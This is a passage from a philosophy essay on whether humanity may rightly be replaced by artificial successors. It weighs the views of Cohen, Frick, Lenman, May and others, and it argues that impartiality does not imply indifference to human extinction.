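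Cohen's attitude lets a person admit that machines could lead better lives than ours and still decline to replace humanity with them. This need not be a preference for one's own side, since a visitor from another planet who came to know humanity could also value it as the particular thing it is, and so have a reason to preserve it. Only the reason based on personal relationships is limited to humans.

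The main objection is that people who want to maximise value can also explain many of Cohen's examples. Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that they can count historical significance as valuable in its own right. An old statue then has a value that its replacement lacks, so keeping it may be the best choice. If this explanation covers humanity too, our history is a reason to preserve us, but a wonderful enough artificial civilisation could outweigh it. Sass also grants that we may have a stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to promote new ones.

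Cohen's objection to replacing humanity holds even if our successors would be better than we are. Once conscious machines exist, his reasoning will also apply to them. People who relied on it to defend humanity's continuation could not consistently scrap those machines just because a better model had arrived.

Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), applies a similar idea to the human species. He thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art and wonders of nature are, and that the right response is to preserve it. Just as we can want tigers to survive without wanting as many tigers as possible, Frick can oppose human extinction without claiming that we ought to create as many happy people as we can. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives,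 many of them horribly and too soon. The difference from extinction is that others will outlive them. Frick's view explains why this difference matters even to someone who does not care how many people there are.

Shiller's token population is a serious problem for Frick. If the survival of the species is what matters, a few thousand people in a reserve would be enough, and machines could have everything else. Frick could say that humanity is valuable for its civilisation, which a reserve could not sustain. But he would then have to explain what the survival of humanity consists in, a question he raises at the end of his paper and leaves open.

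In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns doubts that most people, when pressed, think humanity is simply all the humans alive. They seem to treat it as "some corporate entity, independent of its constituent parts". A company can survive the departure of everyone who works for it. If humanity is like a company, it might survive through conscious machines that carried on human languages, sciences and arguments. Frick's defence is therefore the one that artificial descendants come closest to satisfying. But this kind of survival would do nothing for the humans who were replaced, just as a company's survival does nothing for the staff it has dismissed.

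### Lenman, May and others who doubt that extinction is bad

Some philosophers think all these defences try to explain a loss that does not exist. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts the possible views on human extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad. Further-loss views add that something more is lost when nobody is left. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if we were gone.

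James Lenman's *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) gives the best-known argument that an early extinction is no worse than a late one. Humanity has to end at some point, and Lenman asks why, from an impersonal and timeless standpoint, it should matter when. If the total number of humans doesn't matter, another million years would not make things better merely by adding more of them. Lenman also argues that human history has no natural plot that an early ending would spoil. Someone who thinks every good life makes the world better will deny that the total number doesn't matter, and so will not be persuaded.

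Lenman thinks that people have reasons to care about extinction from the standpoint of their own generation, with its particular concerns, so he does not conclude that we should be indifferent. Shiller cites him in support of the claim that an early end is not bad in itself but, unlike Lenman, treats attachment to the species as a bias that readers should try to set aside. Handfield, a philosopher who also asks how our species should end, agrees with Lenman that the main reasons for prolonging it come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending it eventually, and thinks our descendants may face a tragic choice between the two kinds of reasons.

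In a 2018 essay for the *New York Times*, Todd May argued that human extinction would be a tragedy, because art, science and reason would be lost, but that it might still be a good thing, because people make so many animals suffer. His argument favours artificial successors only if they would treat animals better than we do. People could also stop factory farming without going extinct. Lenman, Handfield and May are among the philosophers most willing to doubt that humanity should continue, but none of them thinks its end would be a matter of indifference.

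### Moral standing, priority and indifference

The charge of parochialism runs together three positions:

1. Minds other than ours, including artificial ones, can have moral standing.
2. Human beings have no priority over them.
3. It does not matter if human beings disappear.

Singer's argument supports the first position if the machines can feel. The second position also requires the premise that belonging to the same group never gives people a reason to favour one another. Williams rejects that premise, and so in practice does anyone who feeds her own children before sending money abroad. Such a parent still thinks that other people's children have moral standing.

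The step to indifference needs another premise, that nothing is lost when one thing replaces another that is equally good. Shiller relies on this premise when he compares the well-being of two populations and favors the one with the higher figure, but Cohen rejects it. The premise does not follow from impartiality. A linguist who thinks Danish is no better than Finnish can still be sorry if either dies out, and would not feel better if someone invented a third language with a more elegant grammar.

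Impartiality can even count against indifference to human replacement. If everyone's interests deserve equal weight, so do the interests of the billions of people who want humanity to continue. Successionists who discount those interests just because they are human are judging interests by species, which is the mistake Page attributed to Musk.

A villager would be parochial if she thought floods in other valleys did not matter, but not merely for objecting when engineers plan to flood her own valley for a reservoir. She may lose the argument if the town downstream desperately needs water, but the engineers have to show that people there need it. No one can make the same case for replacing humans with successors that nobody has built yet, because those successors have no needs.
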